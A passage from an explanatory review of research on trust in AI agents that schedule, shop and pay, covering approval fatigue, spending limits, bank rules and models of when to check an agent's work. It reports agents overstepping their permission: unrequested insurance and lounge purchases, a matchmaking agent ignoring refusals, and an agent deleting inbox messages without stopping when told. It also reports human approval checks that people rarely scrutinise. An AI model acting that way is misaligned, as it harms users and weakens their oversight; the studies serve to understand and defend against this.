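Still, it is striking that trust fell so sharply when the outcome was correct. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, an automated aid's failure damaged trust more when the person ended up with the wrong answer. Lee and See's model can explain the fall because it treats process as a basis of trust separate from performance. The calendar entry showed that the agent could schedule a session but didn't reliably follow instructions.

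The incomplete recovery of trust may be well calibrated. The user had said "always", but by day 7 the agent had complied on only two of three occasions. One participant said, "there is no guarantee it will not repeat the earlier behavior." The logs end on day 7, so they can't show whether trust would fully recover after a month of compliance.

Agents also lose trust when they do too little. In another log, the user had told the agent to go ahead without asking, but it kept asking. One participant stopped trusting it after the second unnecessary request. Oh and colleagues count both doing too much and doing too little as mismatches, so their average losses of trust may include both.

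When participants had to choose between two agents, they preferred the one that asked for approval. In some comparisons, the user required approval. One agent asked first but left out a detail, such as the translation of a phrase, while the other got everything right but acted without permission. Participants chose the agent that asked in 68.3% of these comparisons. In others, the user had delegated the whole task. One agent went ahead without asking but did an incomplete job, while the other did a complete job but waited for approval. Only 15.0% chose the agent that went ahead, although it followed the user's wishes.

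This preference is reasonable because a proposal with too many questions wastes a minute, while a mistaken action has to be undone. It also reflected more than participants' personal taste. When the two agents' work was equally good, participants chose the agent that respected the user's preference about as often when they disagreed with that preference (90.6%) as when they shared it (85.7%).

They also did not object to work just because it was unrequested. They would have accepted correct but unrequested help in only 26.7% of cases when it competed with what the user was doing, but in 97.8% of cases when the agent worked while the user slept, even with errors to fix in the morning. The overnight work consisted of things like drafts and write-ups, which the user could throw away.

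### AI judges that overlooked the problem

Oh and colleagues also tested 23 combinations of AI models and agent software in simulations lasting a week or more. They measured how often each agent went as far as its simulated user wanted, and two other AI models rated how much the user would trust it.

Claude Opus 5, the best performer, matched the user's preference only 52.4% of the time, but the AI judges still gave it an average trust rating of 4.25 out of 5. Across all the tests, their trust ratings correlated much more strongly with the quality of the work (0.70) than with whether the agent respected the user's preference (0.23).

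Oh and colleagues contrast this with the sharp losses of trust among their human participants. The contrast is plausible but indirect, because the AI judges rated simulations while the people rated written logs. Many of the mismatches in the simulations also involved agents doing too little. When users had fully delegated a task, the agents made no valid attempt at it 77% of the time. The human participants tolerated that fault more than overstepping. A direct test would give the AI judges the same logs that people rated.

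The result still casts doubt on AI-generated trust ratings. Chen and colleagues used Claude to rate parents' trust in the matchmaking agent that ignored refusals. A judge that mainly rewards good replies could overestimate users' trust in such an agent.

### What people say, accept and buy

Far more people say they would use a buying agent than say they have used one. Chain Store Age's *Consumer use of Agentic AI shopping assistants lags interest* reports surveys by Radial, a logistics company, in which 58% were open to ordering through an AI assistant but only 6% had done so. In the Ipsos data, 21% of people in China, 24% in India and 9% in the United States said they had let AI buy something automatically. This was about a third of the people open to it in China and two-fifths in India.

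Distrust may not explain the gap. Ipsos did its survey in March, months before OpenAI launched Dots, and many people open to such an agent may not have had one. Some respondents may also have counted an ordinary subscription or automatic reorder as AI, which would inflate reported use.

The two studies of agents are closer to real use than the surveys, but no participant bought anything with their own money. The Virginia Tech students sent emails to a test account, and Oh and colleagues' participants judged other people's imaginary calendars and groceries. The studies had 20 and 30 participants, mostly students and all familiar with AI, so they are better evidence that people object when agents overstep than of how many consumers would object, or how strongly.

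People's reported trust can also differ from how they spend. In Zac and Gal's study, shoppers trusted chatbots less than ordinary search but spent more when they used chatbots. Someone who tells a pollster they would never let an agent buy without approval might still leave automatic purchasing on if it were the default.

Sales records could settle some of this, but the trials described earlier recorded what customers bought after talking to an agent, not what agents bought for them. Shops may also struggle to record agents' purchases. In the PYMNTS Intelligence survey of 1,185 merchants, only 23% could clearly identify which purchases and visits came through AI.

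## Ways to bring trust and behaviour into line, and how they have been tested

Lee and See end their 2004 review with advice for designers, beginning with "Design for appropriate trust not greater trust." They recommend showing operators the system's past performance and how it has varied with the situation, explaining the system's purpose, and revealing its intermediate results in a form operators can follow.

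A shopping assistant built this way might tell customers that buyers returned 5% of the mattresses it recommended last year, but 15% of those that earned the shop a commission. It could also list the mattresses it had ruled out and explain why.

Lee and See call their guidance tentative, though some of the experiments they review support it. In one, a display used brightness to show how reliable each source of information was, and participants gave the reliable sources more weight. In another, training helped people adjust their trust in an air traffic control aid to suit the situation. Both methods needed someone who knew how reliable the system was and was willing to reveal it.

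A shop with a 15% return rate has little reason to publish that figure, since doing so would probably reduce sales, and much cheaper changes can raise trust without improving the advice. Lee and See report that people found websites more credible when they responded quickly and listed a physical address, and that pilots were more inclined to follow advice blindly when it came with detailed pictures. A seller also has a reason to add the human-like features that Lee and See warn about, since filler words alone got more truck drivers to respond to a chatbot's calls.

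A shop with good figures has a reason to publish them, and customers could then treat another shop's failure to publish as a warning. That works only if customers look for the figures and somebody checks them. Even then, disclosure may not be enough, as the bookshop experiment with "Sponsored" labels suggests.

### Measuring the gap during use

Another possibility is to check each person's trust while they use the system. Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026), in *CRiDiT*, built a chatbot that does this. At each step, the software estimates the user's trust (H) and the system's trustworthiness (M), both on a scale from 0 to 1, and takes the difference:

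gap = H − M

If H exceeds M by more than a threshold, the software treats the gap as over-trust and displays a warning: "Please verify the output carefully. The system can make mistakes." If M exceeds H by more than the threshold, it tells the user that the system generally performs well and that they can rely on it. The thresholds were 0.08 for hiring tasks, 0.07 for financial tasks and 0.06 for legal tasks, which the researchers considered the riskiest.

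Fifteen people tried the chatbot, five on each kind of task, and produced 144 recorded steps. In one legal session, a planted fault lowered M to 0.492 while H was still 0.876, a gap of 0.384. After the participant rated the faulty answer, H fell to 0.650.

M depended on a hidden researcher, who planted the faults, decided whether each event counted for or against the system, and scored how serious it was. H came mostly from whether the participant accepted each answer, and the participant's ratings carried only about 15% of the weight, so H mixes trust with reliance.

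The starting values also caused a problem. M began at 0.925, the underlying model's score on the general benchmark MMLU, while participants' H began between 0.54 and 0.75. The software therefore classed all 15 people as under-trusting before the chatbot had answered anything, and its rules called for a message encouraging them to rely on the chatbot.

The warnings had little visible effect. When one appeared on its own, H stayed the same on 21 of 26 over-trust steps. This may understate their value, because someone who checked an answer, found it correct and accepted it could also show no change. Correcting the chatbot's answer narrowed the gap on all six over-trust steps where the researchers tried it. But the hidden researcher counted each correction in the system's favour, which raised M, and participants' trust rose on three of the six. Ding and colleagues didn't assign the interventions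 at random, and they present the study as a trial of the testbed rather than of its effect on users.

In a shop, somebody would have to take over the hidden researcher's job. If the seller did, it could have its software score its own agent at 0.9 and reassure every wary customer. A benchmark score would be no better, because it measures only the model's ability and wouldn't show whose interests the agent serves. Independent testers could pose as customers and compare the agent's advice on products that do and don't earn a commission. Card companies and banks could also compare refunds and disputes across sellers, although they would miss disappointed buyers who never complain.

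### An assistant that gives no advice

A designer can also prevent over-trust by limiting what the assistant does. *Trust by Design* (Hassan, Aboromi and Unkelos-Shpigel, 2026) describes CASELy, a chatbot meant to help university students reflect on social and emotional skills. A student writes about how they would handle a difficult situation at university, and the software comments on the answer. The chatbot then asks open questions, one at a time, based only on what the student wrote. It must not advise, recommend or interpret, and it finishes with a summary in the student's own language.

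The pilot had four participants, all final-year software engineering students. Three had the dialogue and one went through the other stages without it. After about 15 minutes, they filled in a user experience questionnaire and gave interviews. The dialogue group's overall score was 1.50 and the other student's was 0.

Hassan and colleagues conclude that limits on an assistant's role can produce appropriate reliance. Their pilot can't show this, because they measured neither trust nor reliance, and the comparison group had only one student, so the effect of the dialogue can't be separated from that student's mood. Some of the interview evidence even counts against their conclusion. As evidence that the chatbot avoids flattery, they quote a student who said of it, "he tells you that you think correctly", whether or not you do. The earlier comments also included areas for improvement and suggested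 exercises, which look a lot like advice.

The idea could still be useful in a shop. An assistant might ask how a customer sleeps and how much they can spend, then list every mattress that fits, cheapest first. It couldn't praise a favourite, but it could influence the sale by never asking whether the old mattress would last another year. Customers who wanted an opinion would also have to get one elsewhere.

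### When the agent should ask first

An agent that buys things has to decide when to check with the user. Suppose there is a 5% chance that it will make an unwanted purchase of $60 that the user can't return. Buying without asking costs the user $3 on average (0.05 × $60), so asking is worthwhile if the interruption costs less than that. If answering takes 20 seconds and the user values their time at $18 an hour, the interruption costs 10 cents, and the agent should ask.

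Unlike the Trust Gate on the matchmaking platform, this rule doesn't depend on guessing how far the customer trusts the agent. But it doesn't consider whether the agent has permission to decide, and people may want to keep decisions for themselves even when mistakes are rare, as the students with delegation regret did. It also leads to many questions, since with the same figures the agent should ask about any unreturnable purchase over $2.

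Choosing when to check an agent's work is harder in a task with many steps, where an early mistake can spoil everything after it. If each of ten steps succeeds 90% of the time, the whole task succeeds about 35% of the time. For *When Should Users Check?* (2025), Zhou, Roy and colleagues first watched eight people supervise real agents. When a result looked wrong, they usually searched from the beginning for the first mistake, told the agent how to fix it, and waited while it redid the rest.

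The researchers turned this pattern into a model that chooses when to ask. For a user who last checked the work at step i, it estimates how long the rest of the task will take if the next check comes at step j:

T(i, j) = C + P × V(j) + Σ Q(m) × [D(m) + F(m) + R(m, j) + V(m − 1)]

C is the time the check takes, and P is the chance that every step since i is correct. V(j) is the shortest expected time from step j to the end. The sum covers each step m where the first mistake might have happened, and Q(m) is the probability that it happened there. D, F and R are the times needed to find the mistake, explain the correction and redo the work, and V(m − 1) is the expected time from the last correct step. The software works backwards from the end of the task and picks the j that gives the smallest total.

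Zhou and colleagues tested the model with 48 people from a university community, who supervised simulated agents filling shopping carts, editing images and playing a cooking game. Participants took an average of 229 seconds per task with the model's checks, 13.5% less than the 265 seconds they took when they checked only at the end. The extra checks cut task time by about 29% when the mistake came early, but slightly increased it when the mistake came late. Thirty-nine of the 48 participants preferred the extra checks.

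The comparison seems to include only trials in which the agent made a mistake. At the accuracy the researchers assumed, the agent would make no mistakes in about a third of tasks, and the extra checks would only add time to those. The average time saved in practice would therefore be smaller.

The model also counts time but not money. A wrong item in a cart takes a few seconds to fix, while a wrong item that the agent has already paid for may cost $60. Zhou and colleagues suggest adding money and risk to the model, and requiring a check before any high-stakes action, however accurate the agent is. Users may not welcome all these checks. Some participants wanted few checks on shopping because it seemed easy, yet the simulated shopping agent was the least accurate of the three at each step.

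### Approving without reading

An agent's requests for permission protect users only if they read them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of its requests. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so the figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. But Anthropic also paid 1,053 testers to work with the agent and, partway through, replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

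Anthropic published these figures to promote an automated checker, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers were working in a test environment, where they had less to lose than on their own projects. But low stakes can't easily explain the fall over a session, because the stakes stayed the same. Users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes, so they do look harder at some requests. A shopper might likewise pay more attention to one complete order than to a separate question about each item.

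Some people avoid an agent's requests for permission altogether by turning on automatic approval. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of problems with how agents handled files, and automatic approval played a part in 80 of them. These users accepted the risk because the alternative was answering hundreds of requests per session. In 31 reports, the requests showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files.

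*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, attributes repeated approval partly to habit, fatigue and the need to keep moving. A long run of approvals is therefore poor evidence of trust. The study recommends that approval requests show whether the user could undo the action.

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) found that shoppers approve many actions they never asked for, though they may be less hurried than programmers. The 113 participants were Americans who did not work in the software industry. Each supervised a simulated agent through a day of email and travel. Of the agent's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the assigned tasks and seven went beyond them.

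One group had to approve every action. In the second group, an AI model allowed eight of the 18 actions and referred the other ten to the participant, including all seven that went too far. People in the third group first set their own rules for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. For each kind of action, they could tell the agent to go ahead, ask first or never do it.

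| Unrequested action | Approved by people asked about everything | Approved by people with an AI filter | Approved by people with their own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| All seven actions | 40% | 46% | 67% |

The percentages count only the requests that participants saw. People who wrote their own rules had the weakest protection, mainly because they chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and then said yes when asked. The agent carried out 148 unrequested actions in this group, and participants had personally approved 133 of them. This group felt about as much in control as the other groups.

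People who had banned an action outright never saw a request for it, so those who did see one may have been more permissive to begin with. That can't explain the insurance result, because 31 of the 35 people in the group chose "ask" for spending, and the approval rate would still have been 54% if the other four had all refused the insurance. Setting a rule may have made people feel they had already been careful, although Yan didn't test this. The groups also weren't fully random, because Yan recruited extra people for the third group later.

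Some approvals may have been sensible, since a traveller might well want $12 insurance, and nobody was spending their own money. But sellers also typically add insurance and lounge passes to orders. Yan's requests described each action without recommending it, whereas a selling agent's operator could use the request as another sales pitch.

If an inattentive user catches only 13.6% of unwanted purchases, the rate at which the testers caught dangerous commands, asking about the $60 purchase saves about 41 cents on average instead of $3. That is still more than the 10 cents the interruption costs. But if too many questions push the catch rate down to 5%, only purchases over $40 are worth asking about. An agent that asks about every $2 item could therefore make its questions about expensive items less useful.

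### Limits, records and refunds

Telling an agent to be careful doesn't ensure that it will be. Yan cites a safety researcher who instructed an agent to "confirm before acting". It then began deleting messages from her inbox and didn't stop when she told it to. Software that enforces a user's rules is a stronger safeguard, but it can misjudge what a tool does. When Yan simulated bans on different kinds of action, her software missed 14% of the tools it should have blocked.

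A spending limit in the payment system works even if the agent disobeys and the user doesn't notice. KSL's *Your AI can shop for you*, a report from October 2026, says that Visa is building payment systems for AI agents with spending limits and approval controls. A $50 weekly limit would limit the losses of even someone who trusted a terrible agent completely. Like a return policy, it would reduce how much the user needed to trust the agent. The protection would be crude, since an agent could still add four unwanted $12 insurance policies without exceeding the limit.

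Common rules for such payments are at an early stage. EMVCo, a standards body for card payments, published a draft framework in September 2026 and asked for comments by the end of the month. The draft concentrates on purchases in which the system must track the customer's intentions over time, according to Digital Transactions' *EMVCo’s Effort to Reinforce Trust in Card-Based Agentic Commerce* (2026).

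Bank of America, Capital One, ING and other banks published their own principles that month. The principles came with a warning about safety risks, according to PYMNTS's *Banks Say Consumers Unsure AI Agents Are on Their Side* (2026). PYMNTS's *Banks Call for Audit Trail From AI Shopping Instructions to Payment Outcome* (2026) reports that the banks want each purchase to carry a record that others can audit, showing what the customer asked the agent to do. Pizzolato's *Are banks falling behind on agentic commerce standards?* (2026) notes that financial technology and payment companies were already pressing ahead.

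A record like this would help a customer who asked for a medium mattress under $400 and got a firm one for $460. But if the agent followed the instructions exactly and still chose the mattress with the highest commission, the record wouldn't help, because it would show that the customer got what they had asked for.

Some banks keep outside agents away from payments. In October, PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won’t Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026) reported that four of the biggest US banks were turning away agents that used a customer's login. Outside agents could see customers' accounts but couldn't move money on their own. This protects people who trust a bad agent, but it also forces disuse on people who have a good one. Banks may also have a commercial reason to prefer their own agents.

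US federal rules let consumers challenge credit card charges they didn't authorise, as well as certain billing errors. But according to KSL, banks warn that customers may have to pay if they authorised an agent to buy and it misunderstood them. People who turn on automatic buying to save a few clicks may not expect that they could be giving up their easiest argument for a refund, which is that they didn't authorise the charge.

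The Consumer Bankers Association, a trade group for US retail banks, points to possible gaps in the Electronic Fund Transfer Act and the Truth in Lending Act when an agent starts a payment and the consumer doesn't directly authorise it at the point of sale. In a paper on the subject, the association says that fraud in payments between individuals has already exposed gaps in the Electronic Fund Transfer Act. It also lists misaligned incentives, consumer misunderstanding and fraud as risks.

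Lee and See distinguish trust between people, which rests on shared values, from institutional trust, which rests on contracts, legal procedures and formal rules. Guarantees and legal recourse make it easier to trust a stranger because they limit what the stranger can do.

But Lee and See warn that rules support trust mainly in normal conditions and can harm it when something unusual happens. Card rules deal well with stolen card numbers, but a bad purchase by an agent that had permission to buy is a less familiar case. A shopper may therefore be right about the agent's limits and still over-trust the card's protection. Lee and See also cite an experiment in which trust between people fell substantially after the researchers removed a binding contract. The trust of shoppers who have relied on refunds may fall in a similar way if a bank rejects their claim, because they will have had little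 reason to learn how good the agent was.
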